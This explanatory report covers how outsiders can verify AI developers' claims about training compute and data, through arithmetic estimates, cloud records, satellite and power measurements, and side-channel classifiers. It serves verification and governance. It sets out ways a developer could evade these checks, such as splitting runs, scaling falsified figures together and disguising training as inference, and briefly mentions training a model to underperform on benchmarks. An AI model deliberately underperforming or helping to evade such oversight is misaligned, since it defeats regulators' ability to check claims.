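# Verifying AI Developers' Claims About Training Compute and Data

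## What developers claim about training runs, and what a check must show

Developers of large AI models publish only some facts about how they made them. A company may state how much computation a model took, what kind of text it was trained on, or that the company is not training a larger one. Outsiders mostly have to trust such statements. In this field, verification means checking them in a way that does not depend on the developer's honesty.

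A large language model is essentially a file of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which start out random. In training, a program feeds the model text, measures how badly the model predicted what came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The text comes in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and a large model trains on trillions of them. A training run is one continuous stretch of this process. A finished model may take several runs, typically a long one on general text and then shorter ones that teach it to follow instructions or work through problems.

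A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, by contrast, is a speed, the number of operations performed per second. Training runs on AI chips, which are processors designed for this arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 has a theoretical peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s take about 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP.

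Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and the same chips can do both training and inference. Counting the chips in a building therefore doesn't show whether they are being used to train a new model or run an existing one. The two also overlap, because some training methods have the model produce long outputs and then use those outputs to train it.

### Why the question became pressing

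Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts by default as posing systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. The developer therefore calculates the figure that determines whether it must take on those duties. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that the EU, the US and China all rely on developers' self-reporting, and warns that this does not replace outside checks.

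The other push came from employees of the leading AI developers, who published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. A copy of the signatory list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 names that day. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that by the next day the letter had 1,224 signatories and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

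The signatories' reasoning implies a need for verification, although their letter does not use the word and they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement that both would like kept. A promise of restraint is then worth roughly as much as the other side's ability to catch a breach. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the companies want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that can verify a slowdown and bind everyone at once.

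### The claims at issue

Researchers had started on the problem six years earlier, when Brundage, Avin and colleagues proposed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that developers move from stating principles to making verifiable claims. They defined these as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. The claims had to be precise enough for evidence to count against them, but they did not require mathematical proof. Amodo, a hardware firm, also traces the field to that paper in its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, though it now builds verification equipment and so has a stake in the matter. Yonadav Shavit's design for monitoring training through the chips themselves followed in 2023.

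Developers commonly make four kinds of claim about training. The simplest to state is how much compute a model took, but Brundage and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that developers had no common standard for counting it. Without one, two honest companies could report different figures for the same work. Chips can work with numbers of 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits, and an operation on short numbers takes much less hardware capacity than one on long numbers. A developer that starts from a model somebody else trained also has to decide whether to include the earlier compute in the total.

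Developers make claims about what data they used to train a model and, more often, what they left out, such as pirated books or genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. Such exclusions are hard to check completely. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say their methods could verify compliance with a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer can process the last few files with very little compute.

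Claims about procedure cover how the developer used the data, including the code, the settings, the order of the data, and the safety tests run during training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a record of a run could contain, including identifiers for each dataset, the training scripts, software versions, the learning rate and batch size, random seeds, the type of chip, and start and end times. The developer signs the record and ties it to the exact file of weights. This lets a customer confirm that the record belongs to that model, but not that it is accurate.

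A developer may also claim that it did no other large training runs. A limit on training means little without this claim, which differs from the others because it is about something the developer did not do.

None of these claims is about whether a model is safe. Brundage and colleagues observed that narrow properties are easier to verify than broad ones, but that the public mostly cares about the broad ones. A verifier might confirm that a model was trained with fewer than 10^25 FLOP and still learn little about what the model can do.

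### Declared and undeclared runs

To check these claims, a verifier must show that declared runs, meaning those it has been told about, happened as described, and that there are no undeclared runs. Baker and colleagues build their framework on these two tasks and divide each one further. A declaration can be false, or it can be true but describe something the rules forbid. An undeclared run can take place on chips the verifier already knows about, during hours the developer has attributed to something else, or in a data centre the verifier doesn't know about.

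They conclude that a developer who wants to cheat needs only one way to evade verification and will pick the one least likely to be detected. Any verification system is therefore only about as strong as its weakest part. Even a perfect check on declared runs, for example, would not detect an undeclared run in another building.

Ruling out undeclared runs is harder than checking declared ones because there is nothing to examine. With a declared run, the verifier can look for contradictions among the record, the model and the machines. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a similar asymmetry for states. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one. Even documenting what every known team is working on would not show that no other team exists.

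There is hope of verifying developers' claims because large training runs need a great many chips, and the supply of chips is finite. Chips are also easier to track than data and algorithms, which can be copied in seconds and leave little trace. They are physical, they draw power, and a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a scheme called compute accounting, in which a developer shows that it trained nothing above a threshold by accounting for everything else it ran. The developer proves what each workload was, that none of them contributed to a forbidden run, and that together they add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

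Developers must account for nearly all of their chips' working time, and the unexplained share must shrink as data centres grow. Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s and accounts convincingly for 95 per cent of their working time over 90 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the missing 5 per cent could have performed about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well short of the EU's threshold. With 100,000 chips, the same 5 per cent comes to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model that exceeds it. Some gap is normal even when a developer is honest, because chips break down, stand idle and run slower than planned. A dishonest developer could also split a run, doing part of it in the unexplained hours of a known data centre and part somewhere hidden. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

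Compute accounting says nothing, of course, about chips that never entered the books.

### Provers, verifiers and commitments

Cryptographers call the party making a claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier, and AI researchers have adopted both terms. The prover is usually a developer, or a government responsible for the developers in its territory.

Almost every proposal uses a cryptographic tool called a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct a second file with the same string. Suppose a developer finishes a training run in March and keeps a secret record of it, including the code, the settings, the list of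 data files, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. A regulator may want to examine the record in September and worries that the developer will have rewritten it by then. So in March the developer hashes the record and gives the regulator only the string. In September the developer opens the record to an auditor, who hashes it again. If the two strings match, the record is the one from March.

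The string is a commitment. If the developer hashes each part of the record separately and commits to the list of hashes, it can later reveal one part and keep the rest secret. If the secret is short, such as a single compute figure, the regulator could hash every plausible figure until one matched. To prevent this, the developer attaches a long random number to the secret before hashing it, and reveals the number only when it reveals the secret.

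A developer that commits to a training record can no longer change it after learning which parts the verifier wants to see. But the developer can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one, so most of the work in verification is testing whether the record is true.

### A regulator checking a company, and states checking each other

How good a check must be depends on who might be lying and what resources they have. A regulator can legally demand documents, impose fines and protect employees who come forward, and the company generally wants to keep doing business in the regulator's country, so a check that catches careless mistakes and makes lying risky may be enough.

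Brundage and colleagues observed in 2020 that no higher authority can force rival states to comply. Each side's main recourse is to stop complying too, and a state that even suspects cheating has a reason to cheat first. The state being checked may also control the courts, the police, the data centres and perhaps the factories that made the chips. Harack and colleagues assume what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that follows the rules only when it expects to be caught breaking them.

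*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks testing a model from outside, interview key staff and rely heavily on the company's written statements. According to the paper, the two lower levels should find errors but are less likely to find deliberate fraud. The top level, called "treaty-grade", involves several audit teams with no shared dependencies, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted compute, and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that nobody could yet carry out an audit at either of the two upper levels. They estimated that the top level would become possible in late 2027 at the earliest, if serious investment began soon.

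A company with billions of dollars at stake in a model also has reasons to deceive, though unlike a state it usually has no intelligence service to help it. The same authors recommend higher levels wherever the incentive to cut corners is strong.

### What the prover needs to keep secret

Developers would not give a verifier everything it needs to repeat a training run, although that would be the obvious way to check one. The weights are the product, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. The training code and data are trade secrets, and the data may include private information about real people.

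The stakes are higher still for states, which face what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that demonstrates compliance can also make a state less safe. Inspectors might want to confirm that every chip is where the records place it, but a military that depends on those chips will see those records as a list of targets. Arms control proposals have failed over this conflict before. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal verification procedure, partly because effective inspection would have exposed the secrets of civilian biotechnology firms.

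The severity of the conflict depends largely on how much irrelevant information a check reveals along with the relevant part. A method that revealed only whether a run had stayed under 10^25 FLOP would do the prover almost no harm. Much of the technical work in this field aims for something similar, in which a computer that both sides trust takes in the secret record, runs an agreed test, and outputs only a pass or a fail. But Baker and colleagues note that a prover who can read the test in advance may find ways to pass it while still breaking the rule, and that if the verifier keeps the test secret, the prover has to worry about what it might extract.

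Secrecy also gives a cheating developer an excuse to refuse inspection. A developer protecting its weights and one hiding a forbidden run will both turn inspectors away and cite trade secrets. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear inspections, a refusal to cooperate can itself count as a sign of violation. To apply that presumption fairly to an AI developer, the verifier would first need to offer a check that an honest developer could accept without exposing its secrets.

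## Checking a compute figure against arithmetic and business records

The least intrusive check on a compute claim requires no access to the weights, code or data. An outsider can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it processed, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. If a developer has published figures for both, the two estimates should roughly agree. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, explains both methods. The European Commission (2025) put the same two formulas in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* so that developers can work out whether a model has passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

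### Estimating from parameters and data

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights, and the 6 is the number of operations each weight requires per token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the layers, doing two more calculations of about the same size at each one. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the program needs to continue to the layer before it. Together, these add four operations per weight. Updating the weights adds very little because the program does it only once per large batch of text.

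Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the formula counts only the parameters active for each token. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token, and it trained on 17 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 4 × 10^25, about thirty times too much and well over the EU threshold.

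The token count must include repeats, since training on a text twice takes twice the compute. One model in the European Commission's worked examples had only 61 billion tokens of data, but its developer trained on them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion.

The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same text. This computation grows with the length of the text, but is usually a small part of the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the formula with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25.

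### Estimating from hardware

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Developers often report the first two terms together, as chip-hours. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet and depends on the number format. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on 8-bit ones.

Utilisation is much harder for an outsider to know. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, gives 30 to 50 per cent for large runs. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Utilisation also varies considerably with the model's design. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that average utilisation in its experiments fell from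 35.7 per cent with one expert to 22.0 per cent with 32. Few developers publish the figure. When Epoch AI analysed the growth of training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

A wrong guess about utilisation can badly distort the result. One of the European Commission's examples is a model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 H100 hours to train. The Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A model that small would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute under the parameter formula, three times the largest token count in the other examples. More likely, utilisation was far below 50 per cent, or the chips also did work that the formula doesn't cover.

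Some developers report their own utilisation figure. *EngGPT2* (2026), for instance, reports about 235,000 hours of pretraining (the long first run on general text) on Nvidia A100s, an older chip, at an average utilisation of around 21 per cent. Its developers calculate a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, including the later stages, which is far below the EU threshold. Developers generally work out utilisation by counting the tokens processed per second and multiplying by the operations each token requires. If a verifier puts that figure into the hardware formula, it gets the parameter estimate back, so the two agree automatically. For a real comparison, the verifier needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as similar runs by other developers or measurements on the chips.

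### Both estimates for DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for anyone to try both methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s.

The parameter formula gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

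The hardware estimate starts from 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. *DeepSeek Debates*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, says the H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but slower connections to other chips. At the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. To have performed 3.3 × 10^24, they must have run at about 35 per cent of peak.

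That utilisation is ordinary for a large run, so DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. The chip-hours also imply a plausible run length of 54 days on 2,048 chips.

If a verifier accepts any utilisation from 20 to 60 per cent, DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are consistent with any token count from about 8.5 trillion to 26 trillion. The number format adds more uncertainty, because DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers in training V3. Measured against the chips' 8-bit peak, the run's utilisation was only about 17 per cent. An outsider who assumed 35 per cent of that higher peak would have estimated 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, double the figure from the parameter formula.

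The agreement also cannot show that the figures are true, since someone inventing them would have made them consistent. The calculation is more useful for setting an upper limit on compute. If the chip-hours are right, the run could not have reached 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic even with every chip at its theoretical peak, and in 8-bit arithmetic it would have needed more than 50 per cent utilisation throughout.

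### The dispute over the $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also gave a training cost of $5.576 million, which many people took to be the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours, a total that includes the later stages, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so the dollar figure adds no evidence about compute. In *DeepSeek*, heise online describes the figure as a hypothetical rental cost and probably a small part of the total cost.

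DeepSeek's report had already stated that the sum excludes earlier research and trial runs. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* carries a correction saying that its criticism applied mainly to how the public read the figure. Such omitted work can use more compute than the work a developer reports. *It's All Training* (2026) covers every computing job connected with SYNTH, a set of machine-written training text. Producing the final version took 6,145 of 16,044 chip-hours, and the other 62 per cent went on exploratory development.

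SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, an affiliated hedge fund, and the two used them for trading, research and inference as well as training.

Both accounts can be right. If the estimate is correct and all of those chips were available at the time, training V3 occupied about a tenth of the H800s and H100s for 54 days. At the same utilisation, the rest could have performed nearly 3 × 10^25 FLOP over that period. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek hid a run of that size, but a verifier could not have detected one from the arithmetic for V3. To rule one out, the verifier would need to know how DeepSeek divided all its chips between training, research and inference.

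### Close to a legal threshold

Small errors matter when a model is close to a threshold. DeepSeek's later V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The parameter formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3 per cent short of the EU threshold. A text-length correction half as large as Llama 3.1's would put it over. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro partly on texts of up to a million tokens, which raises the correction, but it also redesigned the model to process long texts with less compute.

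The compute figure also depends on what counts as training. The European Commission tells developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic texts, keeps the best 10 for training and doesn't publish them, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer that builds on existing weights must also include the compute used to produce them. Failed experiments, exploratory research and safety testing don't count. Neither does training a "parent" model for distillation, in which a new model is trained to imitate the parent's outputs. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then used distillation to combine their skills in a single V4 model. Under the Commission's rules, it could presumably leave out the compute used to train the specialists.

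Erben and colleagues instead advised against counting general-purpose synthetic data, because developers can reuse it for other models and an auditor can hardly tell which model produced a given text.

The Commission lets developers use either formula if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. For a reported 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, that margin runs from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25, so a developer can easily report a figure below the threshold in good faith for a model that slightly exceeds it.

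### How large a gap counts as evidence

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask developers for both estimates and compare them. The AI Act already requires developers to document their computing resources and training time, and it lets the Commission demand more information. Regulators could add a third estimate based on energy use.

According to the study, honest parameter and hardware estimates can differ by up to a factor of 2. The study treats a gap of more than a factor of 10 as implausible and therefore as evidence of non-compliance. Suppose a developer's token count implies 9 × 10^24 FLOP and its chip records imply 4 × 10^25. These differ by a factor of about 4.4, which is too large for ordinary error but below the study's threshold for non-compliance, so the regulator would have to ask for the figures behind each estimate and look for the cause.

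A developer that falsifies both estimates together can leave no gap between them. If the true figure is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer can multiply its token count and its chip-hours by 0.4. Both estimates then come to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the implied utilisation doesn't change. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison would not detect fraudulent reporting, because the inputs come from the developer. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can count the parameters, but the weights don't include a token count.

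If regulators had to choose, the hardware estimate would probably be the better one to rely on mainly. Chip numbers and running times reveal less about a company's methods than its model's design or the size of its dataset. More importantly, someone other than the developer may hold records of the same chips. Regulators would probably have to accept averages for the whole cluster, because something fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips and individual logs would be unwieldy.

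### Cloud records and know-your-customer rules

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. A provider records which chips each customer had, how they were connected and for how long, so that it can bill accurately and keep the machines running. A customer that uses tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast shared network for two months is probably training a large model. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers could also build a classifier that uses patterns of activity to distinguish training from other work.

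A regulator can turn the same records into a compute figure by multiplying the peak speed of all the rented chips by the hours available and an assumed utilisation. It could get a more precise figure from data on the traffic within and between chips. Either way, the result is an upper bound on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used some of that time for other work. That is enough to clear a small developer, but it can't show how much of a large customer's capacity went into one model.

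Know-your-customer rules deal with undeclared runs by requiring cloud providers to find out who is renting more than a set amount of compute, who ultimately owns the company, and what it wants the chips for. A regulator could then compare these customers with the developers that had reported large models. Banks already identify their customers to prevent money laundering. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, called for a basic version of these rules for cloud providers, covering foreign customers who train highly capable models.

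Cloud records are useful because the provider has no obvious reason to lie for its customer. They are weaker evidence when the developer and the provider are the same company or closely tied, because the regulator is then checking the developer's records against records kept by the same company or an affiliate. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres, and DeepSeek shared its chips with an affiliate.

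A developer can also split its work among several providers so that none of them sees a run large enough to report. The regulator could add up the pieces if every provider reported to it and it could tell which customers were connected, which is why know-your-customer schemes ask about ownership. But Erben and colleagues note that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, where the EU would need other governments' cooperation. As a fallback, they suggest encouraging developers to request their own cloud records and submit them voluntarily as proof of compliance.

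### Inferring compute from performance

When a developer publishes neither token counts nor chip-hours, outsiders can still estimate training compute by testing the model. Researchers have found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its developer increases parameters, data and compute. These relationships, called scaling laws, also make scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, partly predictable. Outsiders can therefore work backwards from a model's scores to the compute that probably produced them.

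For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training compute is known. To estimate the compute of another model, it finds the point on each curve that matches that model's score. It tests the curves by holding back some of the scores and checking that the estimates remain reasonable without them. Where possible, it combines the result with other information about the developer's computing resources.

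Such estimates are rough. Epoch AI gives each figure in its database one of three confidence levels, with 90 per cent ranges that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. At the lowest level, an estimate of 10^25 FLOP has a 90 per cent range of about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26.

Inferring compute from benchmark scores is difficult because developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same compute. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, so the parameter formula gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter less than V3. Yet *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the V4-Flash base model beat the base model of V3.2, an updated successor to V3 with the same number of active parameters, on a wide range of benchmarks. Someone inferring compute from those scores would probably rank the models in the wrong order. To limit this problem, Epoch AI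 restricts some comparisons to models of similar efficiency, but outsiders often can't tell how efficient a secret training method is.

Distillation causes a similar error. A small model that learns from the outputs of a large one can score far better than its training compute would suggest. The high score partly reflects compute used on the larger model, which the EU's rules leave out of the total. DeepSeek used distillation in both V3 and V4. A developer could also deliberately lower the estimate by training a model to do badly on the tests.

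Erben and colleagues suggest using the method to spot-check models that developers report as well below the threshold. If a model reported at 10^24 FLOP performed as well as models trained with fifty times more compute, the regulator would have grounds to ask for the developer's chip records. The reported figure could still be correct if the developer had found a better way to train the model.

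## Estimating compute from electricity, heat and water

Every operation on a chip uses electricity, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the data centre has to remove. The power company meters the electricity, and most of the cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. An outsider can therefore estimate, without relying on the developer's token counts or chip-hours, how much computing a site could have done.

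### From energy to operations

compute = energy used × FLOP per joule

A joule is one watt for one second, so FLOP per joule is the number of operations a chip actually performs each second divided by the watts it draws, including its share of the power used by the servers, network and cooling.

At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If it draws 1.4 kW in all, it performs 2.8 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. A run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, needs about 98 GWh. Over 90 days, that is a steady 45 MW, enough to run about 32,500 H100s.

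The 1.4 kW figure is consistent with measurements. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an experiment in which eight-chip H100 servers peaked at 8.4 kW during training, or 1.05 kW per chip, 18 per cent below the manufacturer's rating. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its data centre estimates, adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment and, at sites run by large cloud companies, another 20 per cent for cooling and power losses, which brings the total to 1.44 kW per chip.

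The energy needed for 10^26 FLOP changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Chips and utilisation | Energy | Average power over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 40% of 16-bit peak | 98 GWh | 45 MW |
| H100, 20% of 16-bit peak | 197 GWh | 91 MW |
| H100, 60% of 16-bit peak | 66 GWh | 30 MW |
| H100, 40% of 8-bit peak | 49 GWh | 23 MW |
| Chips at Stargate Abilene, 40% | 68 GWh | 32 MW |
| Chips at New Carlisle, 40% | 107 GWh | 49 MW |

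The H100 rows assume that power stays at 1.4 kW. Chips draw somewhat less while waiting for data, so the real effect of utilisation is smaller than in the table. The last two rows use Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas (824 MW for the equivalent of 1.02 million H100s), and a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses (1,037 MW for the equivalent of 818,000).

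Efficiency can also change within a single site as the owner installs newer chips. In Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the estimated power per H100-equivalent falls from 1.19 kW today to a projected 0.44 kW in late 2028. A verifier who assumed the wrong generation of chips could misestimate the site's compute by nearly a factor of three.

To set an upper bound on compute, the verifier has to assume the most efficient plausible case. If H100s ran at 60 per cent of their 8-bit peak, 98 GWh would be enough for 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

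Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. The energy figure is therefore independent evidence of compute only if it comes from a meter.

### Estimating a site's power from outside

Regulators may be able to obtain a site's electricity bills, but other outsiders usually have to work from visible equipment and public documents. The substation that connects a data centre to the grid roughly indicates how much power the site can draw. Local authorities often publish air-quality permits, which list the number and size of the diesel backup generators and of any gas turbines. Companies often install enough backup power for the whole site, though Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less true of the largest AI data centres.

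Epoch AI also counts cooling equipment in satellite images. It fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power that reaches the computing equipment. The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. If Epoch AI knows or can guess which chips the owner uses, it divides the IT power by the power per chip to estimate how many chips there are.

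At Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

Product specifications suggest that Epoch AI's model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI had reference figures for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of those figures. This comparison tends to overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same data. Epoch AI estimates that 80 per cent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

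Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, so the model does not cover them. Combining several sources gives a better estimate. Epoch AI had six estimates between 139 and 190 MW for each building at Abilene, and settled on 147 MW.

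Anyone can check these calculations because Epoch AI publishes its method. SemiAnalysis has a similar satellite-based model but sells it to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

In December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Much of the rest may be in smaller data centres, which are harder to find. Even for a site in the database, Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is using the chips.

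All of these figures are capacities. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, because chips stand idle and need maintenance.

### Thermal images of xAI's turbines

In April 2025, aerial photographs contradicted a public account of how xAI was powering Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI had brought in gas turbines to run the site before it had enough grid power. Gas Outlook reports that the company applied in January for permits for 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposed the turbines, then published photographs showing 35.

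Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, who said he had been in contact with xAI, responded that "there are only 15 that are on" and that the company was storing the others on the site, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer*, a news report reposted on e-mc2.gr. The law center sent up another aircraft, this time with a thermal camera, and found 33 turbines giving off significant heat, including at least 18 of the 20 that were supposedly in storage.

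The timeline in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* describes the mayor as speaking for xAI and calls his claim false. The thermal images strongly support the group's case but do not prove it. They were taken from the air some days after the mayor spoke, and although a hot turbine was probably running, its heat does not show how much electricity it was producing.

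Grid records alone would have understated the power used at xAI's site. The Greater Memphis Chamber announced in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* that xAI was drawing 150 MW from a new substation, and that about half of the operating gas turbines would keep running until a second substation was ready.

A similar discrepancy arose at the company's next data centre, Colossus 2. Stanciuc (2026) reported that emails from regulators showed 59 turbines installed for the site (*xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*).

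### Why water is a weaker signal

Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water. Evaporating a litre absorbs about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour (kWh) of heat, so removing 1 kWh takes about 1.5 litres. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator has to drain and replace some of it. This brings total water use to roughly 2 litres per kWh, depending on how often the operator does this.

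In the worked example, about 82 of the 98 GWh reaches the computing equipment and becomes heat. Evaporative cooling towers would need about 160 million litres of water to remove all of that heat, or 1.8 million litres a day for 90 days. Roughly three-quarters of the water would evaporate, sometimes forming visible plumes above the towers, and the rest would be discharged as wastewater.

The same run could use almost no water. In a closed loop with dry cooling, the operator fills the pipes once, and fans blow outside air over them to remove the heat. This generally takes more electricity than evaporative cooling. Many sites combine the two methods and evaporate water only in hot weather, so their water use per kWh changes with the season.

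Water data can give a rough minimum for a site's energy use, because a site that used a lot of water for cooling probably removed at least a certain amount of heat. A verifier checking a limit on compute needs a maximum, which water data can't provide because a site that used little water may still have done a lot of computing.

Permits, utility records and published water footprints give different quantities of water. The Omaha permit gives the flow of water circulating through the cooling towers as 144,480 gallons per minute, or nearly 800 million litres a day, of which only about 1 per cent would evaporate at full load. A utility's meter records how much water a site takes from the public supply, but the figure may be confidential and may leave out well water or recycled water. Published footprints often include water used at power stations. Analysts usually calculate that part from the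 site's electricity use, so it cannot serve as a separate check on an estimate based on electricity.

### Telling training from inference by power draw

Changes in power draw from moment to moment can sometimes show whether a chip is training a model or running inference, but a total in kilowatt-hours cannot. Training, unlike inference, updates the model's weights at the end of each step. The chip spends most of the update moving data to and from memory, so its power draw briefly drops.

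In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

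They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The classifier caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent. Adding a rule to detect the drop in power raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

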